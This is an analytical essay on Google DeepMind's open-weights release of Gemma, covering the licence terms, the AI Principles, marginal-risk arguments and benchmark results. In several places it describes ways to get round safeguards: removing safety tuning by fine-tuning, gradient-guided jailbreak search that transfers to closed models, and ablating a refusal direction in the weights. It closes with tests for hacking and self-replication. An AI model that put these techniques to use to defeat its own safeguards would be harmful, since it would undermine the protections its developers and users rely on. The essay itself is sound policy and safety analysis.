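# Google DeepMind's justification for releasing Gemma as open weights

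## What Google released in February 2024, and the rules it had set itself

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemma, a family of language models that anyone can download. Google released the first two, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on 21 February 2024. They share research and technology with Gemini, the larger models that Google sells access to, but Gemma users get the model itself and can run it on a laptop, alter it and pass it on. Google cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, and mostly cannot see what they do with it, so it also published its reasons for thinking the release responsible. Those reasons matter well beyond the first two small models, because Google has since released Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 for download.

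### Weights, and what it means to give them away

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. The names 2B and 7B roughly indicate how many billions of weights each model has, though the figures in the technical report, *Gemma* (2024), by Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues, add up to about 2.5 billion for the smaller model and 8.5 billion for the larger.

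The first and by far the largest stage of training is pretraining. Gemma 2B learned from 3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and Gemma 7B from 6 trillion, mostly English web pages, mathematics and code. The result is a pretrained model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. It has not yet been trained to refuse any request. Its main built-in protection is that Mesnard and colleagues filtered some personal information and harmful material out of the training text.

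The team trained each pretrained model further, in two steps, to produce an instruction-tuned version that answers users and declines some requests. It first trained the model on example prompts paired with good responses, some written by people and some by other models. Then human raters compared pairs of answers, and the team fitted a reward function r to their choices. It used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so the more A's reward exceeds B's, the more likely the rater is to prefer A. Finally, the team trained the model to write answers that earn a high reward. Google released the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of both sizes, four sets of weights in total.

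Further training of this sort is called fine-tuning, and other people can continue it after the developer stops. A refusal is a pattern in the weights, so someone who has the weights can train it away with much the same methods that put it there. Google expected and wanted people to fine-tune Gemma. According to its launch post, also titled *Gemma*, the company supplied fine-tuning tools for all the major programming frameworks. Pretraining the 7B model took 4,096 of Google's specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a laptop.

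The alternative to open weights, which anyone may download, is access through an application programming interface (API). The user sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's servers, and only the answer comes back. The developer can filter and log requests, close abusive accounts, and quickly replace the model with a corrected version. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's computer.

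Releasing open weights can also affect the security of closed models. In the *Fortune* report *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, Kahn (2024) wrote that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had used access to an open model's internals to automatically generate prompts that also broke the safeguards of most proprietary models. Kahn suggested that such attacks on Gemini might be easier because Gemma is related to it.

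### Where Google made its case

Google spread its justification over three documents with different purposes. The argument itself is in the "Responsible Deployment" section of the technical report, where Mesnard and colleagues set out benefits, risks and mitigations. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, largely because people could already use larger systems.

Most of the launch post describes what Google is offering developers, including the models, the tools and permission for organisations of any size to use Gemma commercially. Under the heading "Responsible by design", Google describes its filtering, fine-tuning and testing, including assessments of the models' "capabilities for dangerous activities". It also introduces a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, which contains a method for building safety classifiers from few examples, a debugging tool and written guidance. The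 toolkit partly replaces the filters that Google would have run itself behind an API, but people who download the model can choose not to use it.

*Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a post on Google's Open Source Blog, explains how Google decided to release Gemma. In it, Anne Bertucio, who worked in Google's open-source office, and Helen King, DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, describe an internal review under Google's AI Principles, which it published in 2018. They write that Google held Gemma to a higher bar than its proprietary models when it evaluated the risk of abuse, because fewer protections exist for open models. They also write that Google would keep exploring API access and staged releases as other ways to release a model.

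Google also had a commercial motive. Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that developers were mixing open and proprietary models in their applications, and that Google hoped to bring more of that work onto its cloud platform by offering both. This doesn't discredit the safety argument, but it gave Google a commercial interest in judging the release safe.

### An "open model", not open source

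Open-source software has a licence that meets an agreed definition, which rules out discrimination among users and uses. Bertucio and King praise this freedom but observe that the lack of restrictions can raise risks in the hands of a malicious actor. Google wanted restrictions, so it called Gemma an "open model", meaning that the weights are free to obtain but the developer's terms govern their use. Jeanine Banks, who ran Google's developer relations, gave Kahn the same reason for the label. Bertucio and King add that open-source concepts do not always fit AI systems, for instance on what counts as a derived work.

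Not everyone kept to this distinction. *Fortune* called the models open source in its headline. More awkwardly, the technical report in effect did the same. When Mesnard and colleagues explain the benefits of the release, they cite "open-sourcing" as a driver of science and innovation, but open-sourcing is a more permissive kind of release than the one Google made.

The restrictions are in two linked texts. The version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024) dated 1 April 2024, less than six weeks after the launch, lets people use, modify and redistribute Gemma on conditions. Anyone who passes the model on must include Google's use restrictions in their own agreement as an enforceable provision, provide a copy of the terms and mark the files they have changed. Offering Gemma to others through an API counts as passing it on. The terms also cover any new model that someone trains on Gemma's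 outputs to make it perform like Gemma, which they call a "Model Derivative".

If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise". This is a real threat to a company that hosts Gemma on a public service. But if someone runs Gemma privately, it is hard to see how Google would learn of the breach or what it could do remotely.

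Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated the day of the launch, forbids using the models for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content, malware, phishing and instructions for making illegal substances. It also forbids spam, defamation, unlicensed legal or medical practice, sexual chatbots and automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as hiring and insurance. The policy does not name weapons, including chemical and biological ones, though its bans on crime and on synthesising illegal substances would cover much weapons-related use.

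The policy bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", with no exception for research, although it does have one for sexually explicit material with a scientific or educational purpose. Read literally, the ban prohibits researchers from breaking Gemma's safeguards to study them. This seems at odds with Google's own aims, because Mesnard and colleagues give safety research as a reason for releasing the pretrained models.

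In a launch-day post also titled *Gemma* (2024), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on language models, complained about a different clause. Under that clause, Google might update the model from time to time, "and you must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Willison pointed out that a major attraction of running your own model is that nobody can change it and break prompts you have carefully tested. He later added to the post that such clauses are not unusual, and that the licences of the image generator Stable Diffusion and of the BigScience research collaboration contain nearly the same sentence.

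The correction is right. BigScience's licence includes both the duty to use the latest version and, in the same paragraph, a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", so Google seems to have drawn on an existing template. But BigCode, a project for open code-writing models, removed the duty from its own version of that licence.

Google soon removed it as well. In the 1 April terms, the clause ends after the words about updating Gemma from time to time. On 9 April, Warkentin and Fine (2024) announced in *Gemma Family Expands with Models Tailored for Developers and Researchers* that Google had listened to developers and changed the terms "to provide more flexibility". They did not list the changes, but this removal fits that description. When Google released the improved Gemma 1.1, it promised on the new model's page that the previous one would stay available.

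Dropping this condition helped developers, but it took away Google's closest equivalent to a recall. If Google had found a serious flaw in Gemma 7B, it could have published a repaired version and cited users' contractual duty to switch to it. Nobody could have enforced that duty on private machines, so the loss was probably small. In April 2026, Google's current *Gemma Terms of Use* still applied the other conditions to the older models, while Gemma 4 had its own licence.

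### The AI Principles of 2018

The review that Bertucio and King describe used Google's AI Principles as its standard. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published them on 7 June 2018, after more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage, as Digital Trends reported in *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. The debate at the time was about weapons and surveillance, but the principles cover everything that Google develops or makes available. *AI at Google* (2018) called them "concrete standards" that would govern the company's research and products.

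The central test is in Google's first principle, that AI should be socially beneficial. Google would go ahead where "the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", so benefits that only narrowly outweighed the risks would not be enough. In its list of applications it would not pursue, Google repeated this requirement for cases with a material risk of harm and added that it would build in "appropriate safety constraints".

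Bertucio and King put the rule differently in 2024, writing that Google releases a model only when it finds the benefits "significant" and the risks of misuse "low or can be mitigated". The 2018 wording requires the benefits to exceed the risks by a wide margin, whereas the 2024 wording sets a separate bar for each. A release could therefore pass the later version without anyone having shown a wide margin. Google had not amended the principles in the meantime; its standalone *AI Principles* document repeats the 2018 test word for word.

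The seventh principle deals with misuse. It commits Google to limiting harmful or abusive applications, and gives four factors for judging likely uses:

- the technology's primary purpose, including how "adaptable to a harmful use" it is
- its "nature and uniqueness"
- its scale, meaning whether its use will have significant impact
- the nature of Google's involvement, from general-purpose tools to custom solutions

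The full text of the uniqueness factor is "whether we are making available technology that is unique or more generally available". Nearly six years before Gemma, Google had already decided that what people can get elsewhere matters. This idea is now called marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. When Google argued in 2024 that Gemma would change little because stronger systems were already available, it was applying a standard it had set years earlier.

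The wording gives that argument only limited support. Uniqueness is one of four considerations, and Google didn't say how much each one counts. Adaptability counts against the argument, because a model with open weights is about as adaptable as software can be. "Generally available" is also vague. It could describe a model behind an API, which anybody can pay to use but whose safeguards the developer still controls. Somebody who wants a model without safeguards would gain little from that model, and possibly a lot from a weaker one that they can download.

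Other parts of the text also give reasons both for and against an open release. The sixth principle favours sharing AI knowledge so that more people can build useful applications. Under the third, Google promises to monitor its technologies after deployment "in appropriate cases", which it can hardly do once it has released the weights.

### AlphaFold and the closed years

Banks told VentureBeat that Gemma "felt like a continuation" of Google's history of open releases. Its many earlier releases included the language models BERT and T5, published in 2018 and 2019. Kahn, however, placed Google until then "firmly in the proprietary model camp" with OpenAI and Microsoft, and Tech Brew, in *Is Google rethinking its open-source AI strategy with Gemma?* (2024), described the company as changing direction. Both accounts are fair, because Google had given away a great deal of research and tooling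 but by early 2024 kept its leading language models behind paid access. It continued to do so with Gemini after Gemma came out.

Mesnard and colleagues cite Gemini and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, as precedents for responsible release. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) describe the process DeepMind followed for AlphaFold. (Koray Kavukcuoglu is also an executive sponsor of the Gemma report.) The project was examined by an internal review committee of machine learning researchers, ethicists, security experts and others, which met every two weeks. DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

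In those conversations, outside scientists persuaded DeepMind to keep predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence, with clear labels, after it had thought of leaving them out. The company was cautious about misuse at first, but came to believe that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers would remain. Many of the experts pressed for free and wide access. The committee then endorsed releasing scientific papers with open-source code, and a public database that began with the proteins of the human body and grew to more than 200 million structures. As of September 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse.

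This procedure is impressive, but it is a fairly loose precedent for Gemma. AlphaFold does one thing, so a few dozen specialists could think through most of what a malicious user might try, whereas a general language model's uses are not limited in this way. The consultation for Gemma also looks thinner, at least on paper. Mesnard and colleagues mention "ongoing engagement with experts internally and externally" without saying who the experts were, how many there were or what they advised. DeepMind also changed its grounds for calling the risk low, from the many practical barriers to causing harm with proteins, which it did not spell out, to the presence of other models on the market.

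## The case made in February 2024: benefits, misuse and a release that cannot be undone

Google did not set out its case as a formal argument, but nearly all the steps are in a few pages of the technical report, *Gemma*, by Mesnard and colleagues:

1. Openness in AI brings large benefits. Open-sourcing is "a significant driver of science and innovation".
2. Gemma in particular will help small developers, lead to new applications and support auditing and safety research.
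3. Some people may misuse it. Google "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent", and it loses the filters it could have run behind an API.
4. The release is irreversible, so Google must put safety first, with tests and safeguards "proportionate to the potential risks".
5. Google has filtered the training data, trained the models to behave safely and tested them.
6. Because people can already use larger systems, Gemma will have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio".
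7. Therefore "the benefit of Gemma to the AI community outweighs the risks described".

Mesnard and colleagues do not rely equally on all of these reasons. When they first conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, they cite only Gemma's usefulness and the fact that larger systems were already available, and they leave out the testing. In their closing discussion, they are confident of a net benefit "given our extensive safety evaluations and mitigations". If Gemma could add almost nothing to the world's risks, the first argument would justify releasing it after fairly light testing, whereas the second requires test results good enough to show that the release was safe.

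### What Google hoped people would do with Gemma

The promise of lower costs is the easiest to believe. Mesnard and colleagues expected Gemma to reduce "economic and technical barriers" for new companies and independent developers, and Google made the smaller model light enough to run on an ordinary processor. In the launch post, Google offered free use on two of its platforms, $300 of cloud credit for new customers and up to $500,000 in total for researchers. Google's *Gemma Model Card* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, links to a notebook that fine-tunes Gemma on a free machine, so somebody with no budget could adapt the model for any purpose.

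The claim about new applications is vaguer. Mesnard and colleagues name science, education and the arts as promising areas but describe no particular application.

Google DeepMind was more specific about research. It hoped the pretrained models would encourage work on transparency and interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour). It also listed auditing among Gemma's uses.

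### Why researchers want weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) best explains why an API is not enough. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also gives the auditor the weights and lets them observe the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) and fine-tune it.

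An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. With only an API, the auditor mostly has to guess and try again. Having the weights also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which can bring out harmful abilities that safety training has hidden. Queries can only show that a fault is present, but looking inside the model can also provide evidence that it is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Queries might turn up cases of this, but if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have much better grounds for ruling it out.

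Google was less keen on this kind of access in 2021. Casper and colleagues note that, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act that year, the company claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as "input/output auditing". Google's position had changed considerably by 2024, though it did not strictly contradict itself, because source code and weights are different things.

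The auditing benefit is also smaller than it first appears. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives evidence about the specific system under audit and how it behaves in practice. Downloading Gemma does not let anyone audit Gemini, and the public would have had little need to audit Gemma if Google had kept it to itself. Outsiders mostly gain a model on which to develop auditing methods that may work on other models.

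A more serious objection is that researchers can have white-box access without a public release. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises and research APIs that would run auditors' experiments without giving them the weights. Google itself described a further option, "restricted weights access", in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), which it sent to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration five weeks after the launch. Under this option, a developer gives the weights only to people it has vetted, as Meta did when it first released its OPT models.

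These options have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody yet knew how to build a research API that was both flexible and secure, and vetting tends to favour people with the right connections. But Google didn't reject the options on these grounds. Bertucio and King write only that the company considered "what access was needed" for the uses it had in mind.

### What researchers did with the weights

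The best evidence that open weights help safety research came from the next generation, Gemma 2. In August 2024, a Google DeepMind team released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a large set of tools for looking inside the Gemma 2 models, mainly the pretrained ones.

The tools are sparse autoencoders. A model seems to represent many more concepts than it has individual activations, so each activation takes part in many concepts and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x at one point in the model and converts it into a much longer list f(x), in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up fixed directions, one for each entry that is not zero. Training minimises

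‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries, and λ sets the price of each one. The autoencoder therefore has to account for each state of the model with only a few directions, and people can often recognise what a direction stands for.

Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders, using over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few university groups could pay for that. The researchers also point out that outsiders find it harder to build on autoencoders that companies have trained on proprietary models.

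Three months later, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Gemma Scope to study why models invent facts. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted these into known (the model got at least two facts right) and unknown (it got every fact wrong). They then looked for directions that were active almost only for one group, and found some, mostly in the middle layers, that separated known from unknown in all four categories.

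To check that these directions influenced the model, the researchers changed their strength. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects, and it also declined to answer about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" direction, it made up facts about a player who did not exist. They had found the directions in the pretrained model, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning had made use of an existing mechanism. Google said it was releasing both versions to allow this sort of comparison.

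It is a good result, but it does not show that the research depended on a public release. Ferrando's team included two of Gemma Scope's makers, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so it might have obtained access privately. The team also found similar but weaker effects in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, another open model. Google judged Gemma's risks against what people already had, and its benefits should be judged the same way. Mesnard and colleagues come close to this when they describe Gemma as adding to "a wider pool of models". They knew from experience why a wider pool is useful, because Llama 2's licence had prevented them from running their own benchmarks on it.

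In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the tools to every size of Gemma 3, including the versions tuned for chat. By May 2026, researchers were using the tools in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

### Misuse that Google could not prevent

Ferrando and colleagues also edited the weights so that the model could no longer use the "unknown" direction, and it then refused far less often. They took this method from Arditi and colleagues, who had found that a single direction also controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers need access to the weights to study refusals in this way, and other people can use the same access to remove them.

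Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that robust protection against deliberate misuse of open systems needs "further work". Researchers already knew that safety training was easy to remove. In January 2024, a month before the launch, Casper and colleagues cited several studies in which fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid it.

Mesnard and colleagues list harms that are an odd fit for Gemma. They mention deepfake images, disinformation and "illegal and disturbing material", although Gemma produces only text, and they do not mention cyberattacks or weapons.

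Google DeepMind treats accidental harm separately from misuse. A model may write something toxic or discriminatory, invent facts or reveal personal information when nobody has asked it to. Without Google's filters, each company that builds on Gemma has to guard against this itself.

In its comment to the US government, Google argued that whoever is closest to the final use of an open model "should usually be held responsible", because the original developer cannot check what people do with it. Google added that rules should ensure that original developers follow good safety practice. Assigning responsibility this way makes some sense, since a hospital that installs a chatbot knows far more about its patients than Google does. But it would also leave Google with less to lose from a bad decision to release.

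### A release that cannot be undone

A company can quickly correct a mistake in a model behind an API, but a mistake in an open-weights model lasts as long as people find the copies useful. Google itself raised the possibility that others could make the model more capable after release by training it further. So the evidence has to come before the release, and it has to cover what others might later turn the model into. Waiting is also worth more than usual, because Google could still have released Gemma six months later but could not withdraw it once it was out.

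Mesnard and colleagues accept much of this. They attribute their emphasis on safety to "the irreversible nature of this release", and add that the harms of open models "are not yet well defined" and that there is no established way to evaluate such models. They take this as a reason for caution, but it is also a reason to doubt their confidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, since nobody has properly defined those harms.

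Their answer is to match the amount of testing to the potential risk. This is sensible for a company with many models and limited time, but the company needs a fair idea of the risk before testing starts. For later models, they write that Google "may need to explore" longer testing, staggered releases or other kinds of access. In a staggered release, a developer might start with an API or a small vetted group, watch for problems and then widen access. They do not commit Google to any of these measures or say how capable a model would have to be to require them.

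Google was a little firmer with the US government, suggesting that guidelines could ask developers to run their most capable models behind an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents" before releasing the weights. It also expected that some future models' capabilities might justify a presumption against open release, for instance if they could speed up the development of hacking tools.

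Gemma became available worldwide on launch day. On Hugging Face, users had to accept the licence first, but Google promised to process their requests immediately, so this was not vetting. The lack of vetting may well have been proportionate for a model that runs on a laptop.

### Safeguards and test results

Google's safeguards began with the training data, which it filtered for child sexual abuse material at several stages, according to its *Model Page*. To test for memorisation, Mesnard and colleagues gave the pretrained models the first 50 tokens of 10,000 documents from each part of the training data and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50. The models had memorised some personal data, but none that Google's detection tool rated as sensitive.

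Google then tuned the models for safety, after which several teams red-teamed them by trying to make them misbehave. Google also gave developers its toolkit and later added ShieldGemma, a set of ready-made safety classifiers announced in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*.

Most of these measures protect against accidents, since an attacker can undo the safety tuning. Data filtering is harder to reverse, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material from scratch. However, Google did not say it had filtered out technical knowledge about weapons or hacking.

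For the main safety result, human raters compared the instruction-tuned Gemma models with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, on about 400 prompts. Mesnard and colleagues report win rates of 58% for Gemma 7B and 56.5% for Gemma 2B, counting each tie as half a win. Raters preferred Gemma 7B's answer 42.9% of the time and Mistral's 26.9%, and called the rest ties.

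Bertucio and King described this clear lead over one competitor as "state-of-the-art safety performance", but a comparison with a single model is weak support for that claim. A win rate also does not measure how often Gemma gave a dangerous answer, since both models could do badly on the same prompt.

The results on automated benchmarks are more mixed. Mesnard and colleagues claim wins on six of the ten safety benchmarks they list. In the selected results below, lower is better for RealToxicity, which measures how toxic a model's writing is, and higher is better for the others, which test for social and gender stereotypes.

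| Benchmark | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | 8.44 | 6.86 | 7.90 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 97.53 | 62.58 | 92.54 |
| BBQ, clear questions | 84.45 | 54.62 | 71.99 |
| Winogender | 64.3 | 51.25 | 54.17 |
| WinoBias, first set | 65.72 | 56.12 | 59.09 |
| WinoBias, second set | 84.53 | 91.1 | 92.23 |

Gemma 2B does especially badly on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, and gets more than a third of them wrong. Mesnard and colleagues also report two different scores for Gemma 7B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It scores 31.81 in one table and 44.84 in another, and trails Mistral in both.

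Better scores would not have settled the matter, because they measure the instruction-tuned models as Google shipped them. They are weak evidence about the pretrained models, which have no safety tuning, or about altered copies. Google could have tested the risk from altered copies by fine-tuning Gemma on harmful examples and measuring what the resulting model could do, but Mesnard and colleagues report no such experiment.

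### The "higher bar"

Bertucio and King drew a test from Google's AI Principles that required Gemma's benefits to be significant and its misuse risks to be low or possible to mitigate. They count research, innovation and wider access as the benefits, and these are probably enough to meet the first requirement.

The case is harder to make for deliberate misuse. Google had conceded that it could not stop malicious fine-tuning, so it could hardly claim to have mitigated this risk and had to show that the risk was low to begin with. Gemma's modest abilities support that. Mesnard and colleagues report that Gemma 7B solved 32.3% of the short programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark and 24.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. A model at that level is unlikely to help a skilled hacker much, although it could still write spam or propaganda.

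Tests of dangerous capabilities would be more direct evidence. Bertucio and King write that Google's evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cybersecurity and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). It is unclear whether the "higher bar" they describe for Gemma means more tests than for Google's proprietary models or a stricter pass mark.

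Google published almost nothing that would let a reader check its safety evaluations. Mesnard and colleagues give no results for CBRN, cybersecurity or autonomous replication, and for the outcome of their "rigorous ethics and safety evaluations" they point to the table of bias and toxicity benchmarks. In the launch post, Google refers readers to the model card for its assessments of dangerous activities. In the model card, Google mentions CBRN tests under the heading of large-scale harm and reports that results were "within acceptable thresholds for meeting internal policies", but it gives no scores or thresholds and does not mention the other two areas. The 2024 copy on Hugging Face has the same wording.

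By late March, Google had told the US government it had found that Gemma's benefits "significantly exceeded the risks". This is stronger than the technical report's "outweighs" and closer to what the 2018 principles required, but Google did not publish the assessment behind it.

Google had a reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a weapons test could help people who want to cause harm. But publishing a pass mark and a result for each of the three areas would have revealed very little. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether Google held Gemma to a higher standard than Gemini.

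## The claim that stronger models were already available, from Gemma 1 to Gemma 3

Google claimed three times in thirteen months that releasing Gemma would barely change the risks from AI, and each time it worded the reason differently. The three versions appear, in order, in the technical report *Gemma*, in *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues, 2024) and in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

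| Release | What Google pointed to | The effect it expected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, February 2024 | "larger systems accessible within the existing ecosystem" | "negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio" |
| Gemma 2, June 2024 | "the number of larger and more powerful open models" | "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | "the number of larger powerful open models available" | "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" |

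In the first version, Google did not say whether "accessible" systems included models behind an API, a distinction that made a big difference in early 2024. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Its scores work much like the Bradley–Terry model that Google used in training Gemma. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) reproduced the ranking for 22 December 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which ran only on servers OpenAI controlled, led with 1243 points. The best open model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, had 1121, so GPT-4 Turbo should have won about 67% of their comparisons.

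GPT-4 Turbo was a worse substitute for Gemma for somebody planning a crime than its score suggests, though, because OpenAI still controlled its safeguards. Its availability still gives the claim some support, since API safeguards also fail.

Google settled the question in the second version by counting only open models, which made the claim harder to defend. In the third it dropped the word "more", so it was literally claiming only that the other open models were larger and powerful, not that they were better than Gemma. This may just have been a change of style, but by March 2025 the old wording would have been difficult to support.

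### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Google's argument is about marginal risk. Six days after the Gemma launch, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out a method for assessing it. An analyst first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how serious that threat already is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the threat, assesses how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and lists the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

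The method can give very different answers for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding flaws in software, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open image generators made this much easier for non-experts, and there were already real victims. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

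By this standard, Google's published case is also incomplete. Google named some broad threats and pointed to other models, but it did not discuss possible attackers or existing defences. It also gave no estimate for any single threat, so "negligible" might have been right for bioweapons and wrong for scams, or the other way round.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their method as a complete way to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot account for risks nobody has thought of yet.

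Researchers still use marginal risk, but they now attach more conditions to it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that a company or regulator must first set a tolerable level of risk, because otherwise many small increases could lead to an unacceptably dangerous release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents marginal risk as one possible approach and calls it "complex in practice". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers choose different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

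The approach most favourable to Google comes from Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open AI models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, and they recommend lighter checks for releases well below the frontier. But they also want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. Google did not report this for any of the first three generations of Gemma.

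### Gemma 7B and the open models of early 2024

Google's first report compares Gemma 7B only with open models of similar size: Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Meta's Llama 2. The scores that Jiang and colleagues published a month earlier can support a claim about larger systems, which these comparisons cannot. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MBPP and HumanEval consist of short programming tasks.

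| Benchmark | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.3 | 62.5 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| HumanEval | 32.3 | 26.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
| MBPP | 54.5 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 60.7 |

The MATH scores are not strictly comparable. Jiang and colleagues took the most common of four answers, which usually raises the score, and Google did not mention doing this for Gemma.

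Llama 2 70B, with about eight times as many weights as Gemma 7B, did better on knowledge but worse at mathematics and coding, so it was larger but not clearly stronger. Mixtral was better than Gemma on all four tests, and Mistral had released both its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. Anybody who wanted a capable open model for a bad purpose could already get a better one than Gemma, with fewer legal conditions. Google's claim is well supported for February 2024 even if only open models count, though it depends heavily on Mixtral.

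### Gemma 2 on its launch day

Google released Gemma 2 on 27 June 2024 in 9B and 27B sizes, and added a 2B model about a month later. In the Arena table that Riviere and colleagues published, Gemma 2 27B has 1218 points and four open models rank above it.

| Open model | Arena score | Available on 27 June 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1262 | No, Meta released it in July |
| Athene 70B | 1245 | No, this version is dated 25 July |
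| Llama 3.1 70B | 1244 | No, Meta released it in July |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1220 | No, this version is dated 28 June |

None of these versions was available on launch day. DeepSeek had released an earlier V2 in May, but the table does not rank it. The best open models in the table that were already available to download were Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, with 1209 points, and Llama 3 70B, with 1206. By this measure, Google's claim about more powerful open models became true only a few weeks after the release it was meant to justify.

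However, Arena scores reflect what people like in a chatbot, and Gemma's 12-point lead over Llama 3 70B means winning only about 52% of comparisons. Riviere and colleagues also compared the pretrained versions of the two models, which matter more to people planning to fine-tune. Llama 3 70B was ahead on four of five benchmarks, including MMLU, where it scored 79.2 to Gemma's 75.2. So at least one larger open model was arguably a little stronger.

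Google could have made the more modest and accurate claim that Gemma 2 27B was about as capable as open models people already had. This would have supported nearly the same conclusion, because a second model of equal ability usually adds little. It would also have drawn attention to the main difference, which is that Gemma 2 27B was less than half the size of Llama 3 70B.

### Testing Gemma 2 for dangerous capabilities

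With Gemma 2, Google published the kind of results it had left out for Gemma 1. Its hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. To test for self-proliferation, or autonomous replication, Google gave the model tasks such as setting up a language model on a cloud server, and divided them into smaller milestones. The weakest model in the comparison, CodeGemma 7B, is a version of Gemma 1 for writing code.

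| Test | CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, the easiest hacking set | 12 of 76 | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking set | 0 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack the Box challenges | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed | not reported | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
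| Self-proliferation milestones | not reported | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

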